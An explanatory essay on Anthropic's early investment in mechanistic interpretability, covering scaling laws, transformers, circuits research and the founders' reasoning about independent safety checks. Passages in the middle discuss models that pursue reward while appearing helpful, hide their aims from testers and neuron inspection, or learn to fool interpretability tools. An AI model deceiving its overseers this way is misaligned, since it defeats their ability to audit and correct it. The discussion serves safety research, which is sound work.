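# Anthropic's early bet on mechanistic interpretability of transformers

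## What do scaling laws, transformers and circuits mean?

Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, in January 2021. Almost from the beginning, some of its researchers worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations a trained neural network performs, down to its parts and their connections. They mainly studied transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The choice seems a little odd at first, because several of the founders were known for making models larger, which requires almost no study of what happens inside them.

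*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the co-founders named in the company's stock-market filing: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. (Anthropic has at times counted Ben Mann, who also came from OpenAI, as an eighth.) Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and left amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). Five of the seven had worked on GPT-3, the large language model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Four had worked on scaling laws, formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).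 Olah had instead spent years studying the insides of neural networks, first at Google and then at OpenAI, as Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million funding round that May, it listed GPT-3, scaling laws and "Circuit-Based Interpretability" among the team's earlier work.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Suppose the model has received the first five words of the sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

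Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Short, common words usually get one token each. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their training text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

The next step, embedding, replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-3 the list is 12,288 numbers long. At this stage the vector for "of" contains no information about Paris. It is the same vector "of" would get in any other sentence, apart from some information about its position.

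The vectors then pass through alternating attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so every position holds a running sum called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the example, one head might put most of its weight on "capital" and another on "Paris", so the vector at "of" would then contain information from both words.

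An MLP layer handles each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and becomes active if the sum is high enough. Some neurons might become active when traces of "Paris" and "capital" occur together, and their output might push the prediction towards "France". This is a simplified example. Nobody designs such a division of labour into a model, and interpretability researchers try to find out whether real models work this way. Much of the answer must lie in the MLP layers, if only because they contain most of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). By Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, a transformer with the usual proportions has two thirds of its parameters in the MLP layers and one third in attention, excluding the embeddings.

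After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "of" into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. To turn these into probabilities, it exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the only possible next tokens were "France", "Europe" and "fashion", with logits of 5, 3 and 2, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The training loss measures how wrong such predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "France", the loss is −ln 0.844, or about 0.17. If it continues with "fashion", the loss is −ln 0.042, or about 3.17. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, over billions of tokens, to lower the average loss. Nobody writes facts about Paris or rules about capitals into the model. If a trained model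 has such rules, it learned them because they lowered the loss, and they exist only as patterns in its parameters.

### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured the loss on text that they had kept out of training. For models with plenty of data, trained until the loss had nearly stopped falling, they fitted this formula:

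L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the average loss per token and N is the number of parameters, again without the embeddings. N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13, which depends on the choice of vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. To see what one doubling of the model does, divide the loss at 2N by the loss at N:

L(2N) / L(N) = 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95

N_c and N cancel, so doubling a model's size lowers the loss by about 5% whatever the starting size. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one with 3 billion. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from about 10% to about 11%.

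Doubling a model's size reduces its loss only slightly, and the returns diminish. Halving the loss by size alone takes about 13 doublings, or a model some 9,000 times larger. The trend was strikingly regular over six orders of magnitude in model size, with no sign of changing at the largest sizes, and Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amounts of data and computation. The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

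Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the large-scale properties of a gas regardless of what most of its molecules are doing. Similarly, the formulas let a researcher forecast a model's loss before training it, but they don't describe the computations that will produce that loss.

The simple formula must eventually fail, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. Later researchers therefore added a constant for the loss that no model can remove, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats that as an open question.

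Loss falls predictably with scale, but Kaplan and colleagues left open whether useful abilities come with the lower loss. They warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. GPT-3 was in part a test of this. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on more than two dozen datasets. They did not retrain the models for each task, and supplied only an instruction and sometimes a few worked examples in the text. Performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the largest model scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score was as good as that of the best systems other researchers had trained specially for the task under the same conditions. Even the largest model did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.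 Abilities generally improved as loss fell, but nobody could have predicted from the loss which tasks would lag.

The further claim, that powerful AI may therefore come soon, is a forecast. Powerful AI here means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. The forecast will come true only if the trends continue far beyond the sizes anyone had tried in 2020 and somebody keeps paying for larger training runs. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the full argument. The computation going into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and simple extrapolation suggested that systems might equal or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It also says that many of Anthropic's staff had thought very rapid progress quite likely ever since the discovery of scaling laws. This 2023 recollection is weaker evidence of the founders'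 views in early 2021 than something they wrote at the time would be. Anthropic also acknowledged that the whole picture might be wrong and that its own work on AI might have biased it.

### Features and circuits

Olah's research started instead with single neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) set out the ideas behind the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal *Distill*. The articles were mainly about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group of people could hope to examine them one at a time.

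In this work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a wheel. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a group of connected features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

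The easiest example to follow is a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. It draws on features in the previous layer that respond to wheels and windows. In this type of network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. At each position, a positive weight means the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means it inhibits it. From these weights, Olah and colleagues worked out that the car neuron responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The wheel, window and car features and the weights between them form a circuit whose function can be described in one sentence.

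A large part of the appeal of an account like this is that it can be tested and found false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change its behavior. The team went further with the neurons that detect curves, setting all the weights by hand using only their understanding of the circuit. The resulting circuit behaved much like the original.

In the layer after the one in the car example, the network has no neuron for cars alone. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and it became a serious obstacle once the research moved to language.

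*Zoom In* puts forward three claims, which Olah and colleagues themselves labelled speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously too.
- Similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

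The evidence for these claims was uneven. For curve detectors, the team had seven separate lines of evidence, including one that involved setting the weights by hand, and together they make it hard to believe that the neurons detect something else. For universality, the team had only what it called anecdotal evidence: curve detectors and one other simple feature had turned up in several vision networks. Universality matters because if every new model had its own unrelated parts, researchers would have to start again with each one, and could at best pick a few important models and hope that these stopped changing. The examples also came from networks that process images, so it was a guess whether anything similar held for a transformer reading text.

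Methods that explain a single output are not enough for mechanistic interpretability. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most affected a network's labelling of one photograph as "car". It may show that the wheels mattered in that photograph, but not how the network picked them out, whether wheels above the windows would have had the same effect, or what will happen with the next photograph. Similarly, a method of this kind could show that "Paris" counted heavily towards the prediction "France". A circuit would have to account for the steps between the two words, and researchers would then want to know whether the same steps lead from "Rome" to "Italy".

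A statement about a circuit is detailed, but it covers far less than the behaviour of a whole model, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. They thought that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about its circuits, but in 2020 they said they had barely begun to understand one vision model.

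## Why did a company founded on scaling take up interpretability at once?

Interpretability was part of Anthropic's plan within five months of the company's start, when circuits research was still young. In May 2021, Anthropic announced a funding round to pay for computation-heavy research on large models. The company said it aimed to develop techniques and tools for making such models interpretable, to make them more reliable, and to work human feedback more closely into their development and use.

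Anthropic gave no argument for the choice in that announcement. The arguments come from two long podcast interviews, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, from August 2021, and the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, from March 2022. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The three founders' listeners probably worried about AI already, and the founders advertised jobs in both interviews. But Anthropic had no product to sell yet, so the interviews are better evidence than anything the founders have said since.

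### A bet on scaling and safety together

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Future of Life Institute that the founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed on the direction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the bet as scaling plus safety. The founders expected larger models to be a big part of the path to general AI, and wanted to study safety with that in mind. They had already been making this bet inside OpenAI, and came to want an organisation devoted entirely to it. Daniela Amodei described work on the models' capabilities as the central pillar, with safety research wound around it like a helix. Interpretability was one strand, along with human feedback, effects on society and scaling laws.

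Dario Amodei compared large models to infrastructure, like a computing cluster or an office. In his view they are neutral to begin with, and what a company does on top of them takes it in a good or a bad direction. (Whether the safety work also lent cover to faster scaling is a separate dispute.)

Arithmetic is one example of why people who study scaling might want to look inside a model. The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but the ability to add can appear suddenly. In Dario Amodei's example, a model with 5 billion parameters always gets multi-digit addition wrong, while one with 100 billion gets it right 70 or 80% of the time. Olah had raised the same puzzle in an interview with 80,000 Hours seven months earlier. He thought the underlying circuits probably changed abruptly at the size where the ability appeared, and he wanted to study that change. This was only a hunch in 2021, but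 it is the most direct link in either interview between Olah's research and the founders' work on scaling laws.

Amodei called current models a laboratory for studying such jumps. He hoped researchers would then have some ideas ready for a more worrying possibility, that AI systems near human level might also change very fast. He said he did not know whether the analogy was right.

Olah's main argument for working at a company that trains large models was access to them. He estimated that safety researchers who used other people's models worked with models one to three years behind the best. Even at such a company, a safety team outside the training effort might lag by six months to a year, because large models need special software and few people know how to handle them. The delay would matter if large models had problems that small ones lacked. Olah's example was that some of the largest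 language models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly when the wording changed. Small models struggled too much with coherence for this problem to show up.

At OpenAI, Olah had worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found neurons that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written name. He said the work would have been impossible without access to a state-of-the-art model.

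The access argument is a decent reason for safety researchers to join a company that scales, but a weaker one for the company to take up interpretability. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's earliest results. The company's first interpretability paper was about tiny transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, which a university could easily have trained. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that universities could do part of the mechanistic interpretability work without large models.

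### Two filters and what gets through both

Amodei's best argument for interpretability in particular was that safety methods work better together when their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose one method catches 90% of the bad things that models do. A second method that also catches 90% adds nothing if it catches the same 90%. If the two methods' errors are uncorrelated, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% gets through instead of 10%. Amodei called this the "P-squared problem", because two independent methods that each miss a fraction P of failures together miss P². He compared it to self-driving cars, which use both cameras and laser sensors to detect pedestrians. Anthropic's methods were to include interpretability, training models on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model against it.

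The calculation is right, but it depends heavily on the word "uncorrelated". Let p be the share of failures that each method misses, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. The covariance of the misses is the share that both methods miss, minus p². The variance for each method is p(1 − p). The correlation is the first divided by the second, so:

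share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Out of every 1,000 failures, the following numbers get past both methods:

| Correlation between the misses | Failures that get past both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would call negligible, nearly doubles the number of failures that get through. The proportional increase is larger when the methods are better. If two methods each catch 99% of failures, they let through 1 in 10,000 when they are independent, but about 11 when their correlation is 0.1.

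A few hard cases can make the two methods' misses correlated. Suppose each method misses 10% of failures. If 5% of all failures are undetectable by either method, and the methods miss the rest independently, both will miss about 5.3% of failures, over five times Amodei's figure. Nearly all of those are the hard cases, which may well be the ones that matter most.

So it matters a great deal whether looking inside a model goes wrong in different ways from testing its behaviour, and there are good reasons to think it does. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Amodei gave the example that people might use a model for days before anyone asks it about cricket, and until then nobody knows what it will do. Olah was more worried about a model that does the right thing for the wrong reasons. A model that tries to help people and one that only tries to get a reward from them might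 behave identically in every test but differently in a situation nobody tested. Human feedback and adversarial training both rely on a model's outputs, so they probably share this weakness. If researchers could read the model's algorithm from its weights, they could see the difference without first finding a situation that reveals it.

In a 2025 essay, long after the decision, Amodei wrote that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you can't rely on it.

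Interpretability can fail because researchers have not yet studied the part of the network that matters, or because they understand only one of several unrelated things a neuron responds to. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a model might also represent something weakly across a great many neurons, which people studying neurons one by one would hardly notice. These failures have little to do with whether a tester thought to ask about a particular topic, so the correlation between failures of interpretability and failures of testing could be fairly low.

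The correlation is unlikely to be zero, though. Researchers can investigate what a neuron does by running many examples through the network and looking at those that activate it most. If the examples leave out some unusual situation, they may overlook the same thing as the testers. A model that could hide its aims from testers might also learn to hide them from people who inspect its neurons. Amodei gave his percentages as an illustration, and nobody had measured the correlation for real safety methods.

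The arithmetic also depends on the second method being good. In 2022 interpretability caught nowhere near 90% of failures in language models. If it were fully independent of behavioural testing but caught only 10% of failures, it would lower the number that got through from 100 per 1,000 to 90, the same as improving the tests from 90% to 91%. The argument therefore supports interpretability as a long-term investment, and only if the method can become far better than it was.

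Many other methods could in principle serve as a second filter, but Amodei favoured mechanistic interpretability partly because so few people were working on it. Several institutions were already training models on human preferences, so he thought Anthropic didn't need to tell the field to go in that direction. Interpretability as a whole was also a big field, but much of it tried to explain why a model had produced a particular output. Amodei knew of no other large organised effort to reverse engineer language models, although he had heard of people who were starting to think about it. If he was right, an extra researcher probably made more difference in reverse engineering than in work on human feedback.

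He thought it would be bad if this went on for long, because the approach should not depend on one team or one person. Anthropic therefore released its first paper on transformers with about 15 hours of video lectures, a description of Garcon (the software its team used to examine models), and PySvelte (a library for making interactive diagrams). Daniela Amodei said the aim was to get more people to do such research elsewhere. Publishing these materials suggests that Anthropic did not see interpretability mainly as a commercial advantage.

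### Olah's reasons before Anthropic existed

Olah had made a case for interpretability well before Anthropic was founded. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote it down in November 2019, after long discussions with him, in the post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) At the time, Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity. In a comment on the post, he called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views, but gave much of the credit for the ideas to his colleagues.

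Hubinger lists four uses for interpretability, in the order of importance that Olah gave them. The first is auditing, in which developers would inspect what a model had learned before releasing it. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and train another. The Clarity team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out what had changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes.

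The second use is design, because engineers who knew why their models worked could build them deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah thought this would also change what people found acceptable. People who have only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not think to worry about a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer calculate a bridge's loads, they will notice when nobody has done so.

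The third use is in training, where people could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. This could weaken the argument about independent checks, because a model trained to look good under an interpretability tool may learn to fool it, and the tool would then be of little use as a separate check. Olah and his co-authors had warned of this danger in an earlier article that Hubinger quotes. Auditing has a similar limit. Hubinger says it should help as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

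The last use is "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to predict data and then study its internals to learn about the world, without letting it act. For instance, they would extract the knowledge of languages inside Google Translate instead of using it to translate. Olah found the idea attractive but doubted it could compete with systems that act on their own.

The 2019 post also gives a reason why scaling and interpretability might go well together. Olah believed that models would become easier to understand as they improved, up to about human level. In his view, weak models lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts, until they surpass people and their concepts become alien. He had found InceptionV1, the photograph-sorting network, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. If the pattern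 held, building larger models would make a company's interpretability research easier for some time. However, a few image networks are weak evidence for a claim about AI in general.

Others doubted that the research could succeed at all. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, thought this was the strongest objection to the research direction. Olah's team had made its progress by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect that to work for much larger networks. Filan saw promising directions for research, but not enough public evidence to convince a reader who didn't simply trust the researchers.

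Olah took the objection seriously. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He had some ideas for closing the gap. Circuits often contain many copies of the same pattern. The curve detectors, for example, are rotated versions of one another, and treating them as one had made their circuit 50 times simpler. Researchers might also find larger structures, like the organs of a body, that would help them decide where to look closely. If the stakes were high enough, society could pay a thousand people to audit a model. He put his chances of success at somewhat over 50%, and added that he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic".

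He also described several degrees of success. At best, people would understand a very powerful AI system completely and be confident that it was safe. Failing that, they might understand one important part and be able to tell whether the model was manipulating them. Or they might catch only some problems some of the time, and still get a chance to start again. In the least successful case he described, they would at least learn how common such problems were as models became more powerful. Olah thought concrete examples of unsafe systems would make it much easier to persuade people to act, including people who wanted a dramatic slowdown. Because the research could be useful even if it fell short, odds of little better than even were more reasonable than they sound.

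Olah had motives besides safety. Neural networks can do things that no human knows how to program, and he thought the obvious question was how they do them. He said that if an alien organism with the same abilities landed on Earth, biologists would fight each other for the right to study it. He also disliked the idea of a future in which people lived happily among machines they didn't understand.

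### Other explanations for the choice

A simpler explanation is that Olah was one of the founders and already worked on interpretability. He had led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, and by August 2021 he had worked on the subject for about seven years, on and off. It would have been odd for the new company to assign him other work. Dario Amodei's 2022 description of the founders fits this well. He said some were excited about interpretability, others about learning from human preferences or about policy, and each had their own guess about the best path within the broad plan.

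Olah had years of results and a good set of tools for image networks, but at Anthropic he moved to language models. He told 80,000 Hours that he had switched only recently and was still an amateur at it. If the company had just been making room for his existing project, he could have continued with images. The move makes more sense if the founders wanted to understand the type of model they were building. In his 2025 recollection, Amodei also calls the focus on language models crucial.

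Both explanations are probably true. Olah brought the programme, and the company's plans determined what he applied it to. I would not assume that the others would have started such a programme without him, since by Amodei's account there was no similar group from which they could have hired someone to lead it.

Recruitment is another possible motive. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that interpretability was "often a draw" for people who joined Anthropic. He said that other companies then set up their own interpretability teams, which took away a competitive advantage but was good for the field. The founders could have foreseen the attraction. According to Hubinger's post, Olah already expected in 2019 that interpretability would appeal to researchers without much computing power, to neuroscientists and to people who liked its old-fashioned scientific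 virtues. However, in August 2021, when Anthropic had 17 people, it most wanted to hire two kinds of engineer for its computing cluster and a security expert. It also wanted a specialist in data visualisation, mainly to support interpretability. These openings look like hiring to support its research, and nothing from the time suggests that Anthropic took up interpretability to attract staff.

The same goes for investors, although the early evidence is a bit more suggestive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the 2021 funding round, and Olah described him as someone who cared a lot about AI safety. The other investors were mostly individuals, not venture capital firms. A visible interpretability programme may have appealed to such people. When Anthropic announced another $580 million in 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, it listed interpretability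 first among its results, ahead of its work on making models helpful and harmless. It also promised tools for looking inside models "to be confident that the safeguards actually work", which is much the same as the argument about independent checks.

But a press release shows what a company wants investors and the public to notice, not what the investors asked for or what they would have done without the interpretability research. By 2022 that research had been under way for over a year, and the rationale for it was older than the company. Funders did not give Olah the idea, though they may have influenced how much Anthropic talked about interpretability and perhaps how much it spent on it.

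Later, the founders began to use the research as evidence of their good intentions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from early 2025, the host asked what Amodei would say to a cynic who thought the company's mission was just marketing. Amodei's first example was interpretability. He said Anthropic had kept a team on it for about four years, despite fierce competition and though the work had no commercial value. This is a fair point about 2023 and 2024, but it is weaker evidence about the original decision, because in 2021 Anthropic had no products and its other research wasn't earning money either.

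The founders also thought that understanding models might eventually have commercial value. Olah told 80,000 Hours that AI systems were becoming capable enough to be useful, and that the obstacle to making money from them was increasingly that they were unreliable and nobody understood how they worked. He hoped that a company good at building trustworthy systems would profit as a result. He was talking about safety research in general, which clearly included interpretability.

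The founders' emphasis has also shifted. In 2025 Amodei wrote that they had made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction", but in the 2022 interview capabilities research was central and interpretability was one of several efforts around it. These statements are compatible, and Olah said in 2021 that Anthropic was making an unusually big bet on interpretability, though he did not say how big. The interviews and announcements establish that the founders had serious safety reasons at the time and that Olah had held his for years. They don't show how much those reasons mattered compared with Olah's presence, the hope of attracting staff or the wishes of investors. The company's planning documents from early 2021, or at least a record of how it divided its staff and computing power, would be better evidence of that.

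## How did the expectation of powerful models bear on choosing slow research?

Anthropic's founders expected AI models to become far more powerful, which was a good reason to want to understand them. But reverse engineering neural networks was slow work in 2021, and if powerful AI was only a few years away, a research programme that needed a decade might finish too late to be useful. The founders have given several answers to this problem, but most date from 2023 or later.

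### What the founders expected, and when they said it

In 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for research proposals on AI alignment, and Olah wrote *Interpretability* (2021) to describe the interpretability work it hoped to fund. He concentrated on safety problems that nobody would think to test for. He named no date for powerful AI, but he acknowledged that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs, where they had reverse engineered about 30% of the neurons. Even if they finished one modern network, he wrote, they would still be far from a general method for networks of any size.

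The Amodeis named no date either when they spoke to the Future of Life Institute in March 2022. Dario Amodei said that anything more than a few years ahead was mostly speculation. He thought developers could possibly reach general intelligence just by making language models bigger, but that this was unlikely in practice. A model trained on the internet learns about chess mainly from amateurs, so even if it imitated its training text perfectly, it would not play like a champion. Some skills, especially physical ones, hardly appear in text at all. Next-word prediction also gives every word the same weight, although two or three sentences may decide the value of a ten-page document. He expected developers to add other ingredients, such as images, external tools and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and then to scale up the combination.

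In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that AI might begin to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions "perhaps in the coming decade". In a footnote, it explained that GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and the best models of 2023 about 50 times as much as GPT-3. Anthropic expected a further increase of about 1,000 times over the next five years, and many of its staff felt that this could bring human-level performance on most tasks. It concluded that the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years was more than 10%. This was a cautious minimum, because it ignored improvements in algorithms and assumed that computation would grow only about fourfold a year, well below the tenfold growth that Anthropic described for the 2010s.

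A few months later, Amodei gave a nearer date in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023). Patel asked when AI would be roughly human-level, and Amodei said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. He was less sure when models would take over most AI research or change how the economy works, but he suspected that all such thresholds would come within a few years.

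In April 2025 Amodei wrote that powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that there was a 90% chance of reaching that point within ten years. He also had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years.

The founders evidently took fast progress seriously in 2021, but they were less confident of it than they later became, so these later dates shouldn't be taken as their expectations at the founding. Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought it was "a 50/50 thing". He was recalling this seven years later, and his doubt was more about whether scaling would work than when. In the 2023 interview he recalled wondering, around 2020, whether models had already learned most of what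 there was to learn about language, and whether developers should now focus on reinforcement learning instead of size. Anthropic also said that in 2019 it had seemed possible that progress would stall at logical reasoning, long-term memory, speed of learning, handling images as well as text, or transferring skills between tasks. By 2023, it said, some of these obstacles had been overcome, and most of its staff had become increasingly convinced that rapid progress would continue. Neither Olah's text nor the 2022 interview contains a plan built around a particular year.

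### A slow method and an uncertain deadline

A small example shows how much the dates matter. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody at Anthropic used them. Suppose powerful AI has a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, a 35% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040. An interpretability programme takes ten years and is useless until it is complete, while a quick safety method, perhaps some form of training on human feedback, is ready whenever it is needed.

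| | AI in 2027 (25%) | AI in 2032 (35%) | AI in 2040 (40%) | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year programme begun in 2021 | Too late | Ready | Ready | 75% |
| Ten-year programme begun in 2026 | Too late | Too late | Ready | 40% |
| Quick method | Ready | Ready | Ready | 100% |

Suppose the finished programme catches 90% of dangerous failures, and the quick method catches 50% whichever of the three dates is right. Averaged over those dates, the programme catches 67.5% of failures if it begins in 2021 (0.75 × 90%) and 36% if it begins in 2026. The slow method is therefore the better choice in 2021 but not in 2026.

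This assumes that the slow programme is certain to work if it has enough time, which nobody believed. Olah put his own chances of success at a little over 50%. If the programme has a 50% chance of working, the early start catches about 34% of failures on average, well below what the quick method catches.

However, a company can do both, and a slow, uncertain project like interpretability can be well worth adding to a quick method even when it would be a poor replacement for it. If the two methods' misses are independent, together they catch 95% of failures whenever the slow one is ready and works. The quick method alone catches 50%. Given the slow method's 50% chance of success, adding a programme begun in 2026 raises this to 59%, and adding one begun in 2021 raises it to about 67%.

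Anthropic did treat interpretability as an addition to its other research. In an online discussion of the 2023 essay, an employee wrote that staff views averaged out to roughly even odds that making AI safe would be easy, hard but achievable, or practically impossible. Much of Anthropic's research at that time aimed at the easier cases, where the employee thought it might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%. The employee called interpretability a high-risk, high-reward bet that "may very well not succeed in time to matter". Anthropic therefore knew about the timing problem by 2023 at the latest, and accepted it for one part of its research.

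### What a head start is worth

In the example, all of the advantage of starting in 2021 instead of 2026 comes from the 35% chance that powerful AI arrives in 2032. Both programmes are too late if it comes in 2027, and both are ready if it comes in 2040. More generally, a head start helps only if the deadline falls between the two finishing dates, here 2031 and 2036. Someone who was sure in 2021 that powerful AI would arrive by 2027 should not have begun a ten-year programme, while someone who was sure it would take until 2040 could have waited.

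The belief that powerful AI is coming soon doesn't by itself favour an early start on slow research. The argument for starting early works best for people who think powerful AI could easily take either five years or twenty. This is fairly close to how Amodei talked in 2022.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that existing systems posed no imminent danger, but that it was prudent to do foundational work before much more powerful ones appeared. Anthropic could hardly have begun this work on language models much earlier. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that models with some of the worrying properties of future AI, such as unpredictability, had existed for only a couple of years. He thought there might have been nothing suitable to study five years earlier.

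Early results could also attract more researchers. Olah thought society might become much more willing to fund reverse engineering once someone had shown that one complete network could be understood. But money can't easily make up for a late start in a field that has to train its own researchers and build its own tools.

A head start has no value if the work doesn't accumulate, though. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that companies and research institutes have spent millions of dollars on interpretability over about fifteen years, yet none of the exciting findings has held up over time. One example is feature visualisation, a method from 2015 for finding what activates individual neurons in an image network. If this is right, a team that started in 2021 would be hardly further along in 2026 than a team starting from nothing. But the claim is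 very broad, and the founders already had evidence against it in the well-tested curve-detector circuits.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* raises a different difficulty, which is that nobody has made clear what the end of the research would look like. This matters for any argument about lead times, because a programme without a finishing point can't be on schedule. Olah had offered three possible definitions of success for a single network:

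- Researchers have a theory of what every neuron does and can prove it layer by layer, by showing that if the theories for one layer are right, the weights must produce the features in the next.
- They can explain every parameter, and ideally predict parameters before looking at them.
- They can write the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and get a network that does the same thing.

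He thought researchers had roughly met all three for curve circuits. These are clear targets for understanding a network, but they don't establish how much understanding would be enough to release a powerful model safely, and on that point the objection seems right to me. The same critique also argues that preventive measures against deception look much more workable. In the example, if a company had to choose one, a quick method that caught 70% of failures would be better than even the early programme with guaranteed success.

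### Would the transformer last?

Short timelines give slow research less time to finish, but they also make it more likely that researchers are studying the right kind of system. A new architecture takes years to invent, test and scale up, so the sooner powerful AI arrives, the more likely developers are to have built it from existing parts. Companies also have little reason to replace transformers as long as larger ones keep getting better. If the founders were right about scaling, someone who studied the internals of a small transformer in 2021 would be learning about a system related to the powerful models to come.

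Amodei came close to this argument in 2022, when the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked whether Anthropic was preparing only for AI that resembled existing systems. He replied that transformers could do an ever-growing range of things once developers added reinforcement learning and the like, and he bet that "they don't have to change that much". If future systems turned out to be very different, he said, researchers who worked on general theories would be at least as badly placed as those who ran experiments. He suspected that the experiments would uncover patterns that carried over anyway. He compared this to biology, where an organism looks hopelessly complicated until one notices that it is made of cells that share the same few processes.

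Olah had a more practical reason to expect findings to last. If the universality claim held, each circuit that researchers understood would help them understand the next model. He suggested "model diffing", in which researchers would compare a new model with one they already understood and check only the differences for safety problems, as programmers review only the lines of code that have changed. This would suit a company that releases ever larger models.

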